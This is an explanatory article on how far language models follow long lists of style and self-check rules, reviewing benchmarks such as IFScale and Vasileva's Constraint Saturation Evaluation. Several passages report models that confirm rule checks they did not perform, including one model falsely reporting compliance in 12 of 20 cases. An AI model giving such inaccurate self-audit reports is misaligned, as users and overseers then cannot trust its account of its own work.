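# Do language models apply the long lists of self-check rules they are given?

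## What would it mean for a model to apply a list of self-check rules?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Developers train it on vast amounts of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People who use them for regular work tend to build up lists of rules, such as "stay under 200 words", "use no exclamation marks" or "never promise a delivery date", adding a rule whenever something new in the output annoys them. Many lists end with an instruction to check the draft against every rule before answering. It is hard to establish whether models do this, because a model can write "I have checked all the rules" without having checked them.

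A rule here is one requirement on the answer or on how the model produces it. Research papers also use "constraint" and "instruction" for this.

### How a model writes, and where its rules come from

A model writes its answer one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. It chooses each token based on its context, which is all the text available to it at that point, including instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and the answer so far. The new token is then added to the context and the process repeats, without changing any of the earlier text.

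Some of the rules in the context come from the user, and others come from a system prompt, which is text that a company or developer places before the conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* collects the prompts that the company uses in its own Claude apps. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 includes rules to use a warm tone, avoid emojis unless the user asks for them or has just used one, and keep bullet points above a minimum length. A later prompt, for Claude Fable 5.1, includes a rule against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", as Willison (2026) noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Users may not see the whole list. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text, the model described further blocks of instructions that Anthropic does not publish, though this is only the model's own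 account. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which instructions come from the company, developers and users, so several people who have never met can add rules to the same context.

Suppose someone asks a model to write an email under 40 style rules, check each rule, and confirm that it has done so. Chen's *Humanizer* is a real list of this kind. It turns Wikipedia's guide to the signs of AI writing into instructions for removing those signs from a text. A program called Hermes Agent loads the full instructions into the model's context when a user calls for them.

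### Why the place of a check matters

Suppose the model writes the email and then lists the 40 rules underneath with a tick beside each. If it reaches rule 23 and finds that it used a forbidden word, it can admit the fault or write a second email further down, but it can't change the first. The instruction to check may still have helped, because it was in the context while the model was writing the email and could have made the wording follow the rules more closely, but the ticks contributed nothing to that because they were written afterwards.

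A check can change the email only if the model does it before writing the email or rewrites the email afterward. The model can check its work in the reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, which is the text it writes to itself before its answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a model without a trace as having to get everything right on the first try, with "no checking". With a trace, the model can try an approach, test intermediate results and drop what fails before it replies. Outsiders cannot read the trace to see whether it contains 40 comparisons, because Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and many of its models hide even that by default.

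The other place a model can apply the rules is in a second pass. The user, or a program acting for the user, sends back the finished draft and asks the model to review it against the rules, then revise it. The model writes the email again from the start, so it can change any word. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes drafting, reviewing and refining as separate requests. It also recommends asking for a self-check, in which the model compares its answer with the rules before finishing. According to the guide, this request catches errors reliably, especially in coding and mathematics, though it gives no figures. The guide makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which it describes as checking its work well without being asked and tending to check too much when told to.

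Experiments support the importance of order, up to a point. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a step-by-step reasoning method called STAR stopped working once the surrounding prompt made the model state its conclusion before reasoning. But a model can also settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a model's final answer could be read from its internal activity before the reasoning began, and that altering this activity could change the answer. So a check in the trace can affect the email but may not. It is also unclear how far this finding carries over to a 40-rule email, which involves many more decisions than a single final answer.

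Diffusion language models are an exception. This less common design fills in the whole text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), one such model, LLaDA-8B, judged factual claims. Its verdict settled in the first few rounds, whether the prompt asked for the verdict or the justification first.

### Three questions about one email

Someone who gets the email back with its 40 ticks can ask whether the email follows the rules, whether any checking affected it, and whether the confirmation is true. People usually want the answer to one of these questions but end up asking another. Nearly every combination of answers is possible.

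A model with good habits may write an email that follows all 40 rules without checking its draft against any of them, and then say that it checked each one. The email is fine, but the confirmation is false. Or the model may draft the email in its reasoning trace, find three broken rules, fix two of them and tell the user that the subject line is still too long. In this case the checking changed the email and the confirmation is true, although the email still breaks a rule. If the same model had reported that the email followed all 40 rules, the checking would have been just as useful, but the confirmation would have been false.

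A check is hard to detect when a model compares its draft with every rule, finds nothing wrong and truthfully reports that it changed nothing. From the outside, this model looks the same as one that has good habits and doesn't check. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened if the draft had broken a rule. A check is real to the extent that its verdict depends on whether the draft broke the rule.

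Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised a similar worry in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* They wanted behaviour that was based on the rules given, not behaviour that only appeared to be. When they gave a model its rules in an opening message, they added a ready-made reply in the model's name, "I understand and will comply with the rules." They had written this confirmation themselves, so it didn't reflect any check by the model. Most of the models they tested broke rules in a significant fraction of cases, and the same reply came before the answers that kept the rules and the answers that broke them, so readers could not use it to tell which answers would comply.

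A self-audit report is a model's statement to the user that it has checked the rules, often as a list with each rule marked as met. It may be accurate or as empty as that stock reply, and models seem to differ. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) looked at the final reports of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, after they had broken a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 such cases, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10. For agents that handle customer records or money, Anthropic suggests a strict rule that the model should say a check was done only if a tool result showed it before the model acted, and should say plainly if it skipped a required check. A self-audit report on an email written in one go, with no tools, would rarely meet that standard.

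### Two ways of counting

The same set of emails can appear to follow the rules very well or poorly, depending on how we count compliance.

Suppose a model writes ten emails under the 40 rules, which gives it 400 chances to break a rule, and it breaks eight. The per-rule rate, the average share of rules the model follows in each answer, is 392 out of 400, or 98%. The all-rules rate, the share of answers that break no rule, depends on how the eight failures are distributed. If each is in a different email, only two emails follow every rule and the all-rules rate is 20%. If all eight are in one email, the rate is 90%. Someone who has to send every email to a customer will care about the all-rules rate, which in this example could be anywhere from 20% to 90% with the same per-rule rate of 98%.

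*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports both figures for IFEval, a test of 541 prompts, calling them "instruction-level" and "prompt-level" accuracy. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the rules and satisfied 76.89% of the prompts in full. The gap is modest because each prompt has only one to three rules. It widens with longer lists. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o, given ten rules at once, followed 85% of the rules but followed all ten only 21% of the time. Researchers still use both measures, as *DIAL* (2026) does, so a reader needs to know which one a single "accuracy" figure refers to.

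What counts as one rule is also partly a convention. A ban on commas applies to every sentence of the email, so it can be broken in many places, yet Kutomanov observes that one stray comma gets the same mark as twenty. A model has more to check with 40 such bans than with 40 requirements that each apply to a single spot, such as the greeting or the sign-off.

### Who decides that an email broke a rule

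Calculating either rate requires knowing which rules the email broke. For some rules, a program check is enough. This is ordinary code, such as a word counter or a search for a forbidden phrase, with no model involved. Mu and colleagues needed only a few lines of code for each of their test scenarios. Program checks take little compute and give the same verdict every time, but the verdict can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the last sentence in bold, the formatting symbols cause a simple search to fail an email that any human would pass. They therefore added a looser score, which repeats the test after removing formatting symbols, the first line or the last line, in every combination, and accepts the answer if any version passes. However, this score can also accept an answer that is slightly too long,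 because removing the first line can bring it under the word limit.

It therefore makes sense to test the checks themselves. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a test that adds more and more rules to one prompt, did this for its program checks. A trial audit led to changes that reversed 8% of the verdicts. In a later comparison with about 500 human labels, 18 of the 19 checks matched the labels every time, and the other did 80% of the time.

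Code cannot check a rule such as "use a warm tone", so researchers use a model judge, a language model asked to decide whether an answer follows a rule. A self-check gives that job to the model that wrote the answer. Two of the 24 rules in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* needed a model judge (one required an analogy, the other a counterargument), and the test left both out of its main pool. That caution is understandable, because in Harada and colleagues' experiment with ten rules, a model judge found that 66% of answers followed all ten, while program checks found that only 21% did.

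### Hits, false alarms and planted violations

How good is a check, whoever performs it? The obvious measure is the share of its verdicts that are right, and for long rule lists that measure is close to useless. Go back to the ten emails, with 8 broken rules and 392 kept ones, and imagine three ways of checking them:

| How the check works | Broken rules flagged, of 8 | Kept rules flagged, of 392 | Correct verdicts |
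|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every rule as met | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 98% |
| Flags one rule in four at random | 2 (25%) | 98 (25%) | 74% |
| Compares the email with each rule | 6 (75%) | 4 (1%) | 98.5% |

Ticking every box without looking gives 98% correct verdicts, only half a point less than a check that finds most of the faults. The other two columns show the difference. A hit is a broken rule that the check flags, and a false alarm is a kept rule that it flags anyway. Discrimination is how much more often a check flags broken rules than kept ones, and a simple measure of it is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Ticking every box and flagging at random both score zero on this measure, while the check that finds most of the faults scores 74 points.

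A check can also score zero by being too severe. *RAILS* (2026), which concerns payments for work done by AI agents, gave model judges 30 matched pairs of reports. The reports in each pair had the same task and wording, but one described sound work and the other described defective work. No judge approved the sound case more often than the defective one. Some judges rejected every defective case, but they rejected every sound case too. This is weak evidence about judges in general, because the identical wording gave them no way to tell the reports apart, but it shows why a hit rate needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate.

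Ordinary emails are poorly suited to measuring either rate. Eight broken rules in 400 are too few to learn much from, and someone must first find them using another check that makes its own errors. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting violations. They take an email that keeps rule 23 and insert a forbidden word, changing nothing else. They then know which version breaks the rule, and they can make as many pairs as the experiment needs. If the check flags one version and passes the other, the cause is either the forbidden word or the randomness in how models choose their words, which repeated runs average out.

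*ProdPilot* (2026), a system that audits AI-written software before it goes live, used this method on its 50 rules. Its program checks flagged all 50 rules on projects that violated them and passed all 50 on projects that complied. Checks on style rules for an email will seldom separate violations from compliance so cleanly. Planted violations may also be easier to catch than natural ones, because a forbidden word inserted into a finished sentence tends to stand out, while a model's own violations come from the same habits it uses when checking. A model that misses planted violations probably misses its own too, but a model that catches them may still miss its own.

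## How many simple rules can a model follow at once?

The first tests of rule-following used very short lists. IFEval (2023) drew on 25 types of rule but put no more than three in a prompt. Jiang and colleagues' FollowBench (2024) started with a plain request and added up to five rules, one at a time, on matters such as content, style and format. Kutomanov, who reviews these tests, reports that almost all of the 13 models in FollowBench did worse with five rules than with one. FollowBench relied on a model judge, which agreed with human experts 88% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (85%).

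Five rules are far fewer than the 40 in the email. To test longer lists, researchers used rules that each require a particular word, because they could write almost any number of these and still check them by program.

### Five hundred required words

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, a test in which the prompt asks for a professional business report and lists between 10 and 500 words the report must contain, each as a separate rule. The researchers took the words from annual reports that American companies file with their regulator, and dropped near-synonyms and variants. They lengthened the list in steps of ten, drew five random lists at each length, and tried them on 20 models from seven providers. A program then searched each report for the words.

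A model could satisfy every rule by printing the list. When a model did that, refused, or wrote something that another model judged incoherent, the researchers sent the prompt again, so the scores are mostly for reports that passed this screen. The table shows the per-rule rate for five of the models.

| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
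| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 65.6% | 41.8% | 18.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when asked to include 500 words, but its reports still left out about 155 of them on average. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline as the list of words grows. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which both write a reasoning trace before answering, stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more, after which their accuracy fell faster and varied more from run to run. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a roughly steady rate. Models such as Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped steeply before the list reached 100 words, then levelled off at between 7% and 15% accuracy.

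Most of the errors were omissions. The others were variants, such as "accountable" where the rule required "accountability". With short lists, many models made both kinds of error about equally often. When the list had 500 words, Llama 4 Scout left out nearly 35 words for each one it altered, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out about seven.

A program can find a missing word with one search, so these were easy faults to catch. Response times give a hint about whether the models with a reasoning trace looked for them. OpenAI's o4-mini took 12 seconds with ten words and 436 seconds with 250, of which it included 87%. With 500 words it took only 29 seconds and included 34%. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, also answered faster with 500 words than with 250, and its score fell from 92% to 52%. These results would fit a model that works through the list in its trace only when the list is short enough.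 But response times can't show what was in the trace, and the pattern is not general, since Gemini 2.5 Pro took about as long with 500 words as with 250.

Extra reasoning helped some models but not others. At 250 words, o3 scored 98% with high reasoning effort and 92% with medium. At 500 words, turning on reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's score from 45% to 52% but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's.

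### The same test a year later

In May 2026 Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, ran IFScale again. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* first repeats the original test on three of the original models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new curves had the same shapes as the old ones. They differed by less than 3 percentage points on short lists and by about 10 at 500 words, which Arize attributes to chance variation over five runs. The close match makes it likely that any later gain came from the models and not from a change in the set-up.

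The gain was large. Newer models included all 500 words, so the original test could no longer tell them apart, and Arize had to build a vocabulary of 10,000 words before it found their limits. Those limits differed a good deal, and so did what happened beyond them:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved most like the older models. It began to omit words at around 750 and left out nearly half of them at 2,000.
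- Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000. Well before that it often returned a refusal error, apparently because a safety filter reacted to chance combinations of words. Arize removed the words that a moderation tool flagged and still had to retry many times.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words. Beyond that it sometimes spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.
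- GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. On very long lists it sometimes started the report and then broke off with a polite message that the request was impractical.

Arize has a commercial interest in the subject, and it made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro in the entire project. The broad result is still hard to doubt, because the jump from about half the words to all of them is far bigger than the noise in the replication, and anyone can rerun the test with the code Arize released. The exact limits are less certain. Arize said it planned to write a formal paper describing the method in full, but neither that paper nor a run on later models seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

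At the top of the range, the test also measures whether a model will write a long enough report. A report with 5,000 required words has to be longer than 5,000 words, so a model can fail because it won't write that much. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 seem to fail more for this reason than because they lose track of rules. The 40-rule email would not run into this limit.

### What required words leave out

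Arize uses required words as a stand-in for the rules people write for real work, such as "don't use the phrase W". It calls its result evidence that long lists are viable, "not proof that every kind of instruction in them is followed". Jaroslawicz and colleagues give a similar warning about the original test.

The warning matters because a required word is an unusually easy rule to follow. The rule specifies the exact text to produce, and a model satisfies it by writing the word once, anywhere. Nothing the model writes later can undo that. A model could work down the list as it writes, including a few of the words in each sentence, without rechecking earlier text. Few of the 40 rules for the email work this way. A ban applies to every sentence, a limit of 200 words depends on the whole email, and "never promise a delivery date" depends on what the sentences mean.

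Some rules are harder than others even when a model gets only one of them. Harada and colleagues, whose ten-rule experiment came up earlier, tested GPT-4o on single rules in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025). The model had trouble with rules that required counting across the whole text. It produced the required number of sentences only 73% of the time and met a rule on a specific character count only 62% of the time. It included required keywords 98% of the time, avoided forbidden keywords 95% of the time, and avoided commas in every case.

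A perfect score on 500 required words shows that length alone doesn't stop a current model from acting on every item in a long list. It doesn't show that the model would follow 500 rules of other kinds, or that it checked its report.

### Eighty rules and almost no perfect answers

Two months after Arize's test, an experiment with a more varied list gave what looks like the opposite result. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, all of which a program could check. Five rules appeared in every list: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models, Qwen 27B and Qwen 35B, which ran with reasoning switched off. The main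 measure was the all-rules rate, over 160 essays per model at each length:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 and 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

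With 80 rules, about four out of 800 essays were flawless. With 40 rules, the same number as in the list for the email, the best model wrote a flawless essay less than a third of the time.

Arithmetic partly explains how this can be true when other models include 500 words without a miss. If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, it follows all *N* rules with probability *p*^*N*. At a per-rule rate of 99%, the all-rules rate is 90% for 10 rules, 67% for 40 and 45% for 80. At 95%, it is 60%, 13% and under 2%. A model can therefore follow 76 of 80 rules on average and hardly ever write an essay that follows all of them.

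Working backwards with the same formula gives a rough estimate of how reliably the models followed each rule. For Claude Sonnet 5, the all-rules rates in the table correspond to following each rule about 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. If the rate had stayed at 96.5% with 80 rules, about nine of its 160 essays would have followed every rule, but none did. By this estimate, the model not only had more rules to break as the list grew but also followed each one less reliably.

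This calculation assumes that failures are spread at random, and they probably weren't. If every essay breaks the same single rule, a model can follow 79 rules out of 80, a per-rule rate of nearly 99%, and still have an all-rules rate of zero. Something like this seems to have happened, because Eliav reports that the all-rules rate also falls to near zero by 80 rules when only the five fixed rules count. For independent failures to produce that result, the model would have to break each of the five rules more than half the time. More likely, it broke one or two of them in nearly every essay. The word-count range is a likely candidate, since dozens of required words are hard to fit into a short essay, but Eliav does not report failures by rule.

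The main difference between the experiments is that a report in IFScale can grow to fit more words and has no other rules to follow, while in Eliav's test the words have to fit into a short essay that must also follow rules about its length and shape. The tests also had no models in common. Arize used several of the strongest models of the time and Eliav used mostly smaller and cheaper ones, so GPT-5.5 might well have done better on Eliav's list. But the choice of models probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, already included 98% of 50 required words.

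### Measuring load with one kind of rule

Adding a forty-first rule to a mixed list gives the model one more item to track and narrows the range of emails that would satisfy the whole list. Either could cause a drop in compliance. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that growing conflict between rules was an important part of the decline on lists of up to ten. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, which presents Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation, goes further into rules that must hold jointly. Rules that each require a particular word conflict less, but all the words still have to fit into one coherent report.

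Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity*, from October 2026, replaces coherent text with a stream of random nouns, ten to a line. The model gets a list of substitutions such as "lake -> stone" and must copy the stream, replacing every "lake" with "stone" and changing nothing else. Each rule concerns its own word, and no replacement word occurs in the original text, so following one rule never makes another harder to follow. If the model makes more errors as the list grows, conflict between the rules cannot be the reason. The rules are all of the same kind, and each position has one right word, so a program can check the output. Shuffling the list separates the effect of a rule's place in it from the difficulty of a particular pair of words.

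Kutomanov tested one model, GPT-4o mini from July 2024, with lists of 1 to 256 substitutions and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. That produced 642,430 places where the model had to make a replacement. The analysis uses the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct replacement:

logit = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

On the logit scale, the effects of different kinds of load can be added. Each doubling of the list's length lowered the logit by about 0.43. A rule's position in the list had almost no effect for the first eight rules, but lowered the logit by about 1 for rules 65 to 128.

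Kutomanov's main result is an "instruction capacity" of 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct, with an uncertainty of five or six rules. This estimate assumes the easiest conditions, the beginning of a short text in which few words need replacing, where the fitted logit is 18.8. Allowing for some tasks being harder than others, a 95% success rate requires a logit of 5.0, so the logit can fall by 13.8. Each added rule lowers it twice, once by making the list longer and once through the rule's own place in the list, and the total reduction reaches 13.8 at the 37th or 38th rule.

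However, a single replacement incurs only the penalties for the list's length and its own rule's place, not those for the other rules' places. With 128 rules, those two penalties total about 4 logits, well within the budget. The fitted curves therefore don't imply that one replacement in 20 goes wrong once the list reaches 38 rules, and Kutomanov says so when defining the measure. The 38-rule figure is better read as an index of how fast a list's penalties add up, not as the number of style rules a current model can follow. It will be more useful once other models have been tested the same way.

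In the same data, how often the rules applied mattered a great deal, even when their number was fixed. This simpler finding may carry over better to real lists. With eight rules and a text made up of just eight different words, all of which needed replacing, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got practically all of them right, although the text was longer. The capacity index fell by half, to 18 or 19, when every word needed replacing. By analogy, a ban on a rare phrase may take up less of a model's capacity than a rule about sentence length that applies in every line of the email. That is a guess from an artificial task, and Kutomanov cautions that the patterns found in GPT-4o mini may not hold for other models.

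In a third of the requests, the model also skipped lines, merged them or stopped early. How often this happened depended on the length of the text and the share of words to be replaced. When those two were fixed, the number of rules made no difference.

### Does the order of the rules matter?

IFScale gives some support to the common habit of putting the most important rules first. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate for the last third of each list by the rate for the first third, so a ratio above 1 means the model missed later rules more often. Models showed little bias on the shortest lists. The ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 words, then mostly settled between 1.0 and 1.5 beyond 300, when models were missing words throughout the list. For GPT-4.1 mini, the ratio was 3.4 at 100 words, 2.9 at 250 and 1.6 at 500.

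The ratio is unstable when a model makes few errors. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning had a ratio of 3.3 at 100 words, based on only about 26 missed words across five reports, and 0.5 at 250 words. The strong models in IFScale made too few errors for order to matter much in a list of 40 rules, but weaker models such as GPT-4o mini already favoured early words at 50.

Models also differ in which end of a list they favour. In Kutomanov's test, GPT-4o mini did worst on the last rules, even though they were closest to the text it had to change. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues asked models to use 3 to 20 given words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured words early in the list, while two of the Llama models favoured late ones. In another study that Kutomanov summarises, Zeng and colleagues found that models did better when the hardest rules came first.

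Reorganizing a list of rules can make a model follow fewer of them. *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, which tests models on increasingly long lists of mixed rules, included a version in which code sorted 20 rules by category without changing their wording. The share of rules that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed fell from 63% to 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini gained about one point each. In another version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the list as a numbered checklist, merging overlapping rules and stating which should take priority in a conflict. Over lists of 8 to 20 rules, this raised the share followed by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no reliable effect for Sonnet. The checklist also ended with an instruction to verify every rule before finishing. No version tested that instruction alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain, if any, came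 from it.

### Layout and placement

Eliav's experiment also varied the layout and position of the rules. Each list appeared as plain text, flowing prose, a table, and Markdown (a simple markup for headings and bullet points). No layout was reliably best. The difference in per-rule rate between Markdown and plain text was mostly one or two percentage points and often changed direction as the list grew. Only Qwen 35B consistently did better with one format, plain text, where its rate was nearly 5 points higher at 160 rules. The all-rules rate was practically zero at 80 rules in all four layouts.

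Placement had somewhat larger effects. Eliav put the same rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message, before the request for the essay. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised the per-rule rate by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Because the better placement differed between models, someone with a long list could reasonably try both places on each model they use.

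Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception to these small differences. With 40 rules, its per-rule rate was 18 points lower when the rules were written as prose than when they were in plain text. With 80 rules, it was 11 points lower. It also did badly with a table. The switch to prose barely affected the other four models. Eliav read the failed answers and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's own rule-by-rule check. If that reading is right, the model was doing what people ask for when they end a list with an instruction to check every rule, but it returned part of the check instead of the essay.

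## Why do mixed rules fail after only a handful?

A model that follows each of *n* rules independently with probability *p* follows all of them with probability *p*^*n*, so small failure rates add up quickly. At a per-rule rate of 98%, the 40-rule email follows every rule only 45% of the time. To get nine emails out of ten fully right, the model would have to follow each rule about 99.7% of the time. At a per-rule rate of 90%, it has slightly worse than even odds of following all the rules on a list of seven.

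Testing each rule on its own gives the wrong value of *p* for the formula. *When Instructions Multiply* compared two estimates of how often six models would follow ten rules at once. Multiplying the rates at which a model followed each rule alone gave an estimate that missed the true all-rules rate by 34 percentage points on average. Multiplying the rates for the same rules when all ten were in the prompt gave one that missed by 2 points. GPT-4o, for example, followed a rule 94% of the time on average when it was the only one, but 85% of the time when there were ten. At 94% per rule, all ten would be followed in 54% of answers. At 85%, they would be followed in 20%, close to the true 21%.

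An average can also hide one rule that the model almost always breaks. In the same study's programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 80% of the rules when given six style rules. If it had followed each rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, 26% of its programs would have been flawless, but only 1% were. The main cause was a limit of 79 characters per line, which the model kept to 97% of the time when it was the only rule but 2% of the time alongside the other five. A licence notice required by another rule may have caused the long lines, but the results don't show this. Kutomanov uses the case to argue that such data cannot separate a model's own limit from the growing difficulty of following all the rules together.

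### Thirty-six rule types, up to twelve at once

The most detailed study of mixed rules is Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation, in its August 2026 version. Models write a short text on a topic such as renewable energy while following 1 to 12 rules drawn at random from 36 types. Some types are familiar, such as including a required word, avoiding a forbidden word, writing an exact number of sentences or making a table of a given size. Others are more like puzzles, such as writing sentences whose first letters spell a word or correctly stating the text's own word count.

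A program checks every rule, and the rules appear in random order. Before sending a prompt, the software discards any combination of rules it can show to be impossible. At 12 rules, that removes about 98% of draws. Vasileva gave roughly 4,500 prompts to each of 15 models, for a total of 369,753 checks.

Averaged over the models, the per-rule rate for a list of *k* rules closely follows a simple law:

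per-rule rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

By this law, models follow a single rule 72% of the time, and each extra rule cuts the rate to 92.2% of its previous value, giving 41% for eight rules and 29% for twelve. Vasileva fitted the law to lists of up to eight rules, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve to within 0.2 percentage points. Individual models differ a great deal from this average (see the per-rule rates below). The last column gives the shortest list at which fewer than half of a model's answers followed every rule.

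| Model | 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | All-rules rate first below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 7 rules |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 6 rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 4 rules |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80% | 73% | 50% | 24% | 3 rules |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 28% | 12% | 12% | 3 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 2 rules |

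Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three rules or fewer. Vasileva calls the drop a phase transition and notes that a limit of five or six rules is close to estimates of human working memory, but does not claim a shared mechanism. The comparison is less striking because the limit depends on the choice of rules as well as the models. It would be higher with easier rules and lower with harder ones.

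Vasileva checked that the longer lists were not simply made up of harder rules. The average difficulty of the rules, measured one at a time, was about the same at every length. Vasileva also divided the prompts at each length into an easy, a middle and a hard third. The easy and hard thirds scored 94% and 44% with a single rule, but both scored near 1.5% with nine or more. This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because a random draw of ten rules nearly always includes some hard ones, so even the easy third of the long lists wasn't very easy.

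### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures on different rules are nearly independent, so the share of answers that follow every rule is approximately the product of the rates for each rule. The published figures don't fit that claim if we apply it to the averages. With eight rules, the average rate per rule is 41%, and 0.41 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%, but 5.7% of answers followed all eight.

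Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging over very different models. GPT-5.5 followed 80% of the rules on lists of eight. If failures were independent, 17% of its answers would follow all eight rules, while a model that followed 12% of the rules would produce almost no such answers. The average of these estimates across all 15 models is about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three-quarters of that.

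The remaining gap, from 1.5% to 5.7%, must come from differences among a single model's answers. Some prompts happen to get mostly easy rules. Some answers break nearly every rule at once, for example when the model refuses the task. Suppose a model refuses half of its prompts, breaking all eight rules each time, and in the other half follows each rule 82% of the time, independently. Its average per-rule rate is 41%, but 10% of its answers follow all eight rules.

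The table has evidence of such clustering within single models. GPT-5.5 followed each rule 86% of the time on average when given six. If failures were independent, 40% of its answers would have been flawless, but the actual share was at least 50% and only fell below that at seven rules. Claude 4.7 Opus averaged 80% per rule when given five, which would make 33% of its answers flawless, but at least half were.

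The low correlations that Vasileva reports are compatible with clustering. For 601 pairs of rule types, Vasileva measured how strongly their outcomes went together, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the model always follows both or breaks both. The average was 0.067, and just over half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. But the figure for each pair is the median across models, which leaves out a minority of models whose failures cluster strongly. Small correlations also add up, because eight rules form 28 pairs. In a standard statistical model of shared success (the beta-binomial), if eight rules are each followed 41% of the time, a correlation of 0.067 raises the chance of following all eight from 0.08% to about 0.5%.

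Vasileva also compares the all-rules rates with a prediction that assumes the rules are independent, and finds that models beat it on lists of 1 to 11 rules. The gap is largest, at 26 points, when there is only one rule. Independence makes no difference with one rule, so that gap must come from how the prediction was calculated. It seems to use each rule type's average rate over all list lengths.

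*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using tasks with one to three format rules. All 14 models followed every rule more often than they would have if the rules failed independently, by 3 points with two rules and 6 points with three. The paper attributes this to tasks that make all their rules hard to follow. The per-rule rate did not decline as rules were added, so the all-rules rate fell from 33% with one rule to 13% with three only because there were more rules to break. Three rules may be too few to show the decline that Vasileva found.

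The low correlations do support the narrower conclusion that particular pairs of rules seldom interfere with each other. The few strong correlations occur where two rules depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences breaks both a sentence-count rule and a rule that the sentences' initials must spell a word. Only one pair had a correlation below −0.05. Vasileva therefore sees no way to get models to follow a long list by choosing compatible rules, and argues that the only real remedy is for models to follow each rule more reliably.

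That may be less true of ordinary style rules, which often overlap in meaning. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language have a correlation of 0.87 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.58 for Mixtral. If ten of the email's 40 rules are variations on "be clear", a model will tend to follow or break them together, and the probability of a flawless email will be higher than *p*^*n*.

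### Which rules fail first

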